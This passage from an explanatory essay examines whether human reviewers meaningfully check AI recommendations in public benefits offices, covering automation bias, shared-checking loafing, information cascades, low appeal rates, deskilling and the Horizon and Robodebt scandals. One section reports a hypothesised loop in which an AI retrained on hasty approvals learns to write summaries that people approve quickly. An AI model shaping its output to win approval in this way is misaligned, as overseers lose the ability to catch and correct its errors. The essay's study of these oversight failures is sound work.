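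Taken literally, the committee's standard is very demanding. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, even experienced pathologists moved towards the AI's estimates, so a caseworker who sees "refuse" before he opens the file will probably be influenced by it. He could meet all the ICO's criteria and still not meet the committee's standard. To be sure of meeting it, he would probably have to decide the claim before seeing the AI's answer.

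The standard has no legal force so far. The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and prior approval for high-risk systems. The government had two months to respond, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

### An older duty to find things out

British public authorities may already have a duty that they can't remove by appointing a nominal reviewer. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, finds this duty in a 1976 court case about grammar schools.

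Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to everyone. After an election, the new council decided to keep them, which meant choosing pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the earlier scheme. In the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

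Huq argues that an official who signs an AI's recommendation should face the same test. If the AI materially influences the decision, a reasonable inquiry has to cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it should find out about it. This would apply even where a person is meaningfully involved, so a public office couldn't avoid the duty by adding reviewers. For example, before the benefits office could lawfully refuse people based on its AI's reading of irregular pay, it might need to know how often that reading is wrong, which it couldn't learn from the fact that caseworkers usually agree with the AI.

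But Huq is proposing how courts should apply the old case, and its test is easy to meet. Courts mostly let the authority decide how far to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. That seems right for an office that has never tested its AI, but an office with a reassuring test report from before the launch might well satisfy a court, even if the report was several years old.

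### Should the law rely on reviewers at all?

All these rules assume that a person with enough training, time and authority can catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that lawmakers never checked this assumption. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about risk scores. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" human input. In Washington State, for instance, agencies may use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews those decisions.

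Green explains that human review appeals to governments because they want officials to treat everyone alike, which favours an algorithm, but also to respond to each person's circumstances, which favours human judgment. Having a person review the algorithm's decisions seems to give them both. But he finds that the policies rarely cite evidence that reviewers protect anyone, and that when they do mention research, it is usually to warn that people rely on algorithms too much. He reads the vast majority of studies as suggesting that people can't reliably do any of the jobs the policies give reviewers.

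He thinks such policies can also do harm. A government that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm make decisions may adopt it once a human is there to catch its errors. If the human doesn't catch them, the public is worse off than if the government had never adopted the algorithm. The agency and the company that sold the algorithm can then blame the official at the bottom, whose position Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

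Green would make an agency justify each system in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions, rather than ban algorithms or let them run alone. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. Otherwise, the agency would have to produce evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. It would then publish all this, and could start using the system only after the public had reviewed and approved it.

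The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Staff at the Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline did resist wrong scores. Even an unreliable reviewer can be useful. If a caseworker catches half the AI's errors and hardly ever rejects a correct recommendation, claimants are much better off with his review. The recruiters with the 85% AI, by contrast, overturned too many correct answers to help. This variation weakens Green's general claim about people's abilities but strengthens his demand that each agency test its own reviewers.

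His plan for public approval has weaknesses too. Few people have time to study a technical report on a benefits system, and those who do may not be the ones who claim benefits. A majority could approve a system that treats an unpopular minority badly. Reviewers are also likely to be most alert before launch, so the agency would have to repeat its tests later. The Joint Committee's proposal for prior approval of high-risk systems would partly answer the first objection if a specialist regulator gave the approval.

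### The case for keeping the reviewer

The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. It warned in 2025 that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave organisations unsure what they have to do. But it would still rely on reviewers for protection, and would improve the conditions they work under. It says reviewers need time to react and real authority to depart from the system's answer without fearing the consequences. The system should also show them how confident it is and give a clear reason for its answer, on a screen designed to encourage critical thinking.

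The EDPS also defines its terms more strictly than the ICO does. It considers oversight meaningful only if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A caseworker who missed every error could still count as meaningfully involved by satisfying every item on the ICO's list, but not under the EDPS's definitions. However, the EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, so no office has to meet these definitions.

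There are reasons to keep human reviewers besides catching errors. Crootof and colleagues, whose work Crick summarises, point out that organisations put people into automated systems to justify decisions, take responsibility for them or slow them down. A claimant may want to explain to a person that her bonus was a one-off and that her rent is due on Friday. Green himself accepts that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. But a caseworker who only clicks "confirm" does none of this for the claimant.

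The two approaches differ most when an office can't show that its reviewers improve anything. Green would not let the office use the system, whereas the EDPS would let it continue but expect it to supervise the system as though there were no reviewers.

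## Why so few colleagues and members of the public object

The caseworker confirmed the refusal over a one-off bonus, but other people could have stopped it. A colleague might have noticed the AI misreading bonuses in other claims, and the woman herself could have appealed. But each had some reason to think somebody else had already checked. If nobody objects, the next person who wonders about the system finds a long record without complaints and may take that as a reason to trust the AI.

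### Two checkers who count on each other

Engineers often make a machine safer by duplicating a part. If a part and its backup each fail one time in ten, independently, both fail together only one time in a hundred. Offices try to do the same with people by asking for a second signature. But unlike a machine part, a person knows about the backup. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people feel less responsible for a task because others share it, and social loafing when they put less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

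In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check the decisions of an automatic controller, which they believed was reliable but not perfect. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at a nearby desk was checking the same decisions. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions, and people with a partner checked 85. At least one of the two partners checked 125 decisions on average, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. If each partner had checked as many decisions as the people working alone, the pair would have covered about 137.

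The controller in that experiment never made a mistake. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the automation did fail, and people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Pairs did no better than one person. The drop disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. People seem to make less effort when nobody can tell who did the work, which is a problem for an office whose log shows who clicked "confirm" but not who read the payslips.

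Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that nurses lacked the time and staff for independent checks and sometimes saw no point in them. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today".

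A second check can still be very useful. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to find a rare letter in images that imitated breast X-rays. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent searchers. In a second experiment, second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks and spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did, but pairs still found far more letters than people working alone.

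These participants had only one task, whereas the plant operators had three, and Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may encourage loafing. People searching alone also missed most of the letters, so a partner still had many to find. A benefits office with a long queue and an accurate AI probably resembles the chemical plant more closely than the letter search does.

Seeing someone else's answer first affects people's behaviour outside the laboratory too. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covers more than 1.1 million women in England, whose X-rays two specialists examined in turn. When the first specialist wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to agree if the first's decision was visible. But hiding that decision had no clear effect on how many cancers the pair found, so the study is better evidence that the second specialist copies the first than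 that copying causes harm.

### Inspecting after a machine

Reviewers may also rely on a machine's check as they would on a colleague's, and look less carefully themselves. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked first. The robot marked every defect for three-quarters of the session, then missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while those working alone found 4.2.

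The two groups spent about the same time on the images, uncovered about as much of each one and rated their own effort equally high. Cymek and colleagues think the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. The sample was small, and performance did not drop in an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags alongside a robot. But if the result holds for file review, a record that a caseworker had the payslips open for five minutes would be weak evidence that he could have spotted the bonus.

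### How two people can decide for everyone

Colleagues can also influence one another when each is fully responsible for his own work. An information cascade begins when people have good reason to ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen among fully rational people. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model of "herd behavior" the same year.

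Suppose the benefits office's AI handles claims with irregular pay either well or badly, and at first both are equally likely. Caseworkers decide one after another whether to rely on it for these claims. Each has private evidence, perhaps from a few files he knows well, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. He can see what his colleagues chose but not why.

1. The first caseworker has only his own evidence, so he follows it.
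2. The second can work out what the first one's evidence was. If her own agrees, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied and she follows her own.
3. If the first two both chose to rely on the AI, the third knows that two pieces of evidence favour it. Even if his own evidence is against it, the count is two to one, and there is still a 70% chance that the AI handles these claims well. He relies on it too.
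4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have made the same choice whatever his evidence. She is in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her.

The first two caseworkers are both right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start afresh. A cascade therefore begins with any given pair 58% of the time, and it is wrong in 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%, of cases. This figure stays the same whether ten people follow or ten thousand. (In the original paper, people toss a coin when the evidence is tied. Their choices then reveal less, and about 25% of cascades are wrong.)

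If the caseworkers instead voted in secret, each using only his own evidence, every extra pair of voters would make the majority more reliable.

| Number of caseworkers | Chance that a secret majority vote is wrong | Chance that the last to choose in turn is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 15.5% |

So a long line of caseworkers who agree is slightly more reliable than a vote of five independent ones, and much less reliable than a vote of 21. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that this happens because people see only each other's choices. If they could also see the evidence behind those choices, they would eventually settle on the right answer. In one of the real cases the paper cites, patients turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the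 queue had done so.

### Where a real office differs from the model

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold in an office, and some of these differences make the problem worse. Caseworkers who read the same files on the same screen after the same training don't have independent evidence, so the first two may make the same mistake for the same reason, which makes a wrong cascade more likely. The model also assumes that evidence takes no time to collect, but caseworkers have to spend time collecting it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people are more inclined to copy others when they have to pay for their own information. Someone who expects to follow his colleagues anyway has little reason to open the payslips. Finally, people in the model care only about being right, while the Polish clerks also feared their supervisors.

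Another helpful difference is that caseworkers can talk, so one with doubts can describe the file that caused them. They also decide many claims over the years, and an appeal sometimes shows who was right. Few know exactly what each colleague decided before them, although a new recruit soon learns whether people in the office usually check.

In the model, a cascade is also easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose one caseworker circulates a payslip that the AI misread. A colleague with private doubts now has two pieces of evidence, the payslip and his own doubts, against the original two, so he goes back to following his own evidence. But this works only if he realises that the agreement rests on two people's evidence. If he thinks that forty colleagues each reached their own view, one payslip won't persuade him.

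### When everyone sees the same recommendation

Researchers have rarely applied these models to reliance on AI, as *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) points out. One exception is *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies the labels that social media platforms use to warn of false news. In its model, every user sees the same AI prediction and the judgments of earlier users. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's own impression, the first user follows it whatever she thinks. Her judgment then adds no information to the AI's prediction, so the second user follows the AI too. The same is true of every later user, so the recorded judgments never include any evidence from people.

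In a benefits office, several people may see one recommendation, such as the caseworker, a supervisor and the official who handles a complaint. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and each of them would be right 70% of the time without it. The evidence in the AI's answer is then worth about 2.6 independent human opinions, by Lu and colleagues' formula:

log(0.9/0.1) ÷ log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 2.6

All three people reasonably accept the answer, but it is still only 90% likely to be right. The judge who cited Stefany González Escarraman's VioGén score when refusing her a restraining order may likewise have added no evidence that the police's decision was right.

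Each person who follows the AI here does better than she would on her own impression. As a group, people who follow it avoid overriding its correct answers with weaker human judgment, but they also lose the doubts that could have corrected its wrong ones. Lu and colleagues find that this trade-off remains as the AI improves, because a stronger AI makes fewer mistakes but those mistakes are harder for people to overturn.

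Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment on judging news and found that real people followed the AI less readily than people in the model do. Although the AI was more accurate than the participants, the average participant gave it less weight than her own impression. But she gave it as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people, so she seems to have trusted her peers little. Most participants never followed the AI on its judgment alone, while a minority followed it immediately. Cascades can therefore explain some of the agreement in an office, but probably not all of it. Some caseworkers in a cautious majority should still object if they look at the evidence and feel free to speak.

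### What the claimant can't see

The woman with the bonus has better evidence about her pay than anyone in the office, but the refusal letter may say only that her income is above the limit. If the office describes the software as decision support, it may not tell her that an AI read her payslips. If an official's name is at the bottom of the letter, she could easily assume that he checked the figures. The office may then take her silence as a sign that he got them right.

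She also can't compare her case with others. If the AI misreads bonuses in 200 claims, each person sees only their own refusal, which might be correct or might result from a mistake on the form. Only the office holds all 200 files, and it has no reason to search them for bonuses until somebody points out the fault.

Even a claimant who suspects a mistake has to decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble. If it takes her six hours and she values her time at £12 an hour, appealing costs her £72. An appeal to recover £600 is then worthwhile if she thinks she has at least a 12% chance of winning, but an appeal to recover £60 isn't worthwhile even if she is certain to win. An AI that underpaid thousands of people by £60 might therefore provoke hardly any appeals. Appealing is harder for people who are ill or struggle with forms, and they often need the benefit most.

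### Few refusals reach an appeal, but most appeals succeed

Some of the best figures on how rarely people challenge a refusal come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans. For many expensive treatments, the insurer must first agree that the patient needs them, a step called prior authorisation. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures below cover all decisions and do not show which involved AI.

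According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

Newer figures leave out how many people appealed. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and that 67% of appeals succeeded. These numbers come from fewer insurers and exclude urgent requests, so the differences from 2024 don't show that insurers became stricter or that appeals became harder to win.

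The people who appealed were not a random sample of those whom insurers refused, so their results do not show that about 80% of all refusals in 2024 were wrong. A patient is more likely to appeal if her case looks strong, the treatment matters a great deal or her doctor's office will do the paperwork. Those who accepted the refusal may have had weaker cases, or they may have been too ill or discouraged to fight.

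The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to how many refusals were wrong. If we assume for simplicity that every appeal was decided correctly, then appeals overturned about 380,000 wrong refusals, or 9% of the 4.1 million. Nobody appealed against another 88.5%. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, but auditors could by re-examining a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not.

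The error rate, q, counts wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, so it is not the same as the share of refusals that were wrong. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full, and appeals provide no evidence about whether those approvals were correct.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, either. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, in which case the reviewer may have applied the rules correctly to the file he had. Insurers also have their own reasons to grant appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's official quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to refuse many requests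 and approve the ones that are appealed.

Success rates vary widely with the type of care. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general found that 18% of refusals for nursing-facility stays led to an appeal, and 95% of these appeals succeeded. For long-term care hospitals, 36% of refusals led to an appeal, and only 36% of the appeals succeeded. The type of care with the lower appeal rate had the higher success rate, which would make sense if people with the strongest cases were the first to appeal, but this pattern doesn't hold across insurers. In 2024, members of Kaiser's plans appealed against 1.6% of refusals, the lowest share of any large insurer, and had the lowest success rate, at 51%. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and may settle many disagreements before they become refusals, so low appeal rates can have different causes.

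Patients can't easily use these figures to judge their own chances. KFF points out that insurers don't have to report the results of appeals by type of treatment or give the reasons for them. The figures they must publish include nothing about AI. A patient refused a nursing-facility stay might well appeal if she knew that 95% of such appeals succeed.

### When the regulator is slow to listen

People can also complain to an outside regulator, such as Britain's ICO, which might notice a pattern that no single claimant could see. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that the ICO faced a threat of legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of data protection complaints. Critics compared its new way of sorting and investigating complaints to a "digital bin".

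Those are accusations, and a regulator that receives more complaints than it can investigate could reasonably start with the most serious. But a faulty decision system may produce many small complaints rather than one serious one. A single letter about a misread bonus would look minor, and an official who set it aside might never connect it with the other 199. The ICO did take up Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's tools, but few claimants could produce a comparable one.

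If people believe that the regulator won't act, fewer of them will complain, even if the systems are getting worse. An office could then cite the drop in complaints as evidence that the public is satisfied.

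## Why scrutiny is hard to rebuild

Suppose a newspaper finds a dozen claimants whose bonuses the AI misread, and the minister orders caseworkers to check every refusal properly from Monday. By then the office may have too few caseworkers, and some will never have decided a claim without the AI. A proper check could also uncover years of mistakes that the office would have to correct.

### Skills that fade without practice

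In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people lose the ability to step in. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where a computer handled normal operation and a person had to watch it and take over if it failed. Operators had learned both jobs by running the plant by hand, which automation stopped them from doing. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average when they are least practised.

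Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The benefits office could lose such skills quite quickly. If 10% of caseworkers leave each year and their replacements always work with the AI, then after seven years fewer than half the staff (0.9⁷, or 48%) will have ever decided a claim without it.

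In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that managers could keep people alert by giving them something to record, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "confirm" takes even less attention. She also asked how a person is supposed to know which of a computer's decisions to accept if the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough.

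A caseworker is in an easier position than a plant operator because he can look up the rules, ask a colleague and take an hour over a difficult payslip, while an operator may have minutes. Bainbridge's paper is also an argument drawn from other people's studies, so it doesn't show how fast skills fade in file review.

### Did doctors get worse after using AI?

The best-known recent test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an image-recognition AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those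 done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below their original rate without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

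Nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after, so the two groups may have differed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the number of adenomas, but a larger share were men, which should raise it. The result held after adjusting for age and sex, but the clinics had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations, so the analysis could not fully adjust for why patients were examined. Detection rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, as would happen if those high rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

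Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. For the same reason, three months with an AI seem unlikely to have erased abilities they had built up over an average of 27.6 years. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. A hospital could presumably reverse that more easily than a loss of skill.

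A Norwegian trial fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

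Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That is only mildly reassuring for the benefits office, which would keep its AI running, as the Polish clinics did. A modest decline in the Norwegian trial also can't be ruled out, because it counted only larger polyps and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

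*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling (the loss of skill through lack of practice) in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran that study, have since called it "hypothesis-generating".

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing some practice need not be harmful. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, clinicians can give more attention to the rest, as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs for when the tool is missing or wrong. For a reviewer, though, the skills the tool takes over are largely the ones needed to catch its mistakes. The caseworker needs to know how to read a payslip to notice that the AI has misread one.

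### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which use language models to carry out many steps by themselves. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, and it asks for approval so often that people begin to give it automatically. They also do less of the underlying work and gradually understand it less well.

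Their paper reviews other research and contains no new experiment. Its strongest evidence is about what happens while people are reviewing, such as automation bias and approvals given out of fatigue. In one study it cites, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests.

The evidence of lasting decline is more limited. It includes programmers' accounts of their own difficulties and an early study in which people writing essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. The essay writers weren't overseeing anything, and a brain measurement doesn't show that someone will later miss an error. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session. The longer ones mostly test whether people rely on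 the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it.

So the evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should design agents around what a human reviewer can manage, and the short-term effects would be reason enough to do that even if the slogan were false.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users judge a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is fair, but rapid change also makes today's findings about reviewers a poor guide to how people will work with later systems.

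They also worry that poor review could make the AI worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as success and train the next version on it. In the benefits office, if the AI is wrong on 10% of claims and caseworkers catch only 20% of the errors, they approve 8,000 wrong recommendations a year. A supplier that retrained the AI on those approvals would teach it to repeat the mistakes, and might also teach it to write summaries that people approve quickly. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't claim that anyone has observed it in a public office.

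### What it costs an office to admit a fault

The office could retrain its caseworkers, but it would also need enough of them. In the earlier example, it cut staff time from 50,000 hours a year to 10,000 when the AI arrived. Deciding a claim by hand takes 30 minutes, so if the office switched the AI off, the remaining staff could decide only 20,000 of each year's 100,000 claims, leaving 80,000 undecided. A manager who discovered that the AI was wrong on 5% of claims might keep it running because a long delay would hurt far more claimants than the errors do.

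The office may have lost its manual procedures too. When the benefit rules change, the supplier has to update the software, but nobody has an urgent reason to update a handbook that caseworkers no longer use. After a few years, the software could be the only complete account of how the office applies the rules. A caseworker told to check the software would have to start from the legislation.

That makes the supplier hard to replace, because a rival would need to reconstruct those rules, move the records and probably run both systems side by side for a while. The supplier may also be the only organisation that can tell whether a suspected fault is real, and it has a commercial reason to decide it isn't. Changing supplier might not bring more careful review. De Jong expects tools that deliberately slow people down to lose out to faster ones, because organisations measure speed.

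Correcting past decisions may be the largest task. The office refuses 30,000 claims a year. If it learned that the AI had been misreading bonuses but couldn't tell which claims were affected, it would have to reopen every refusal. At 30 minutes each, one year's refusals would take 15,000 hours, which is more than the whole staff works in a year. Five years of refusals would take 75,000 hours, and the office would then have to pay any arrears it owed.

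The office's benefit from admitting a fault, by contrast, doesn't grow in the same way, because repairing the AI prevents roughly the same number of future errors whether it happens in the first year or the fifth. An office that thinks only of its own costs therefore has a stronger reason to keep quiet the longer a fault lasts. It could repair the fault without telling anyone, which would help new claimants but not the woman with the bonus.

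Poland's profiling of the unemployed ended mainly because of outsiders, as did three much larger scandals. Those scandals involved accounting software at Britain's Post Office, a fixed calculation at Australia's welfare agency, and a harsh repayment rule combined with a statistical risk score at the Dutch tax authority. None of these cases involved a modern AI model.

### Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office required sub-postmasters, who run local branches, to use Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made branches appear to be short of money. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them itself. Wrongful suspensions, terminations and prosecutions spanned more than two decades, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025). Some people had to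 repay a small sum, while others went to prison, according to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

A rule of evidence made the accusations hard to fight. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the rule's history. Under a 1984 law, a computer's output counted as evidence only if somebody showed that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing that requirement in 1997. Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

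This rule was more demanding than it sounds, because a sub-postmaster could see only her own branch's accounts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of faults at other branches. Many sub-postmasters later recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else had the problem. The claimant with the bonus is in much the same position.

The Post Office had plenty of warnings. Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster in Wales, began questioning Horizon's figures in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants the Post Office had hired, reported faults in Horizon. The Post Office ended the firm's work two years later. The public inquiry concluded that Post Office bosses should have known about the faults but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate",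 as Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

Bates and 554 others then sued together. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had agreed to pay the group £57.75 million, but legal costs took most of it. The Court of Appeal overturned some convictions in 2021. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. By the time the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*, a response to the first part of the inquiry's report, 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion in total.

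Even after this, the Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, although the judge had found the later versions more reliable than the early ones.

The review of old decisions is also unfinished. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and critics say it is reviewing those cases too slowly. The same department is now testing an AI to select benefit claims for review. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) covers a separate dispute over Capture, another piece of Post Office software, and reports that an influential group sees a "clear case" that convictions linked to it are unsafe.

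The legal presumption that computer evidence is reliable has also proved hard to remove. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). But in a House of Lords debate that March, a peer complained that the "absurdity" of holding computer evidence to be reliable would remain, and asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules for civil courts as well as criminal ones (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

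The government has some reason to be careful, because prosecutors use computer evidence in huge numbers of ordinary cases, such as driving offences, and having to prove that every device had worked could slow the courts badly. Its call for evidence therefore proposed changing the rule only for evidence that software generates, including AI, and leaving out breathalysers, photographs and text messages. Prosecutors who relied on the benefits office's AI might then have to show that it worked, but they would not have to do this for an email.

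### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's welfare agency began a scheme later known as Robodebt. It compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records. Where the figures didn't match, it divided the annual income by 26, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Averaging income over the year worked badly for anyone with irregular pay. A woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, even when she was out of work and correctly claiming benefits. The agency would then demand money back unless she could prove what she had earned, sometimes several years earlier. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but the agency automated most of the process in 2016.

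A federal judge later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned that this use of averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The agency didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the point. The tribunal's decisions at that level were not public, and the agency kept sending the same demands to other people.

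The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the scheme that April but didn't settle whether it was legal. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

Publicly funded lawyers then looked for a test case. When they brought one for Madeleine Masterton in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Giving up one debt was far cheaper than losing the whole scheme. The agency also dropped the debt of their next client, Deanna Amato, but she could still claim interest on money it had taken from her tax refund. The government conceded her case in November 2019 and stopped raising debts by averaging alone. It began refunds in 2020, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

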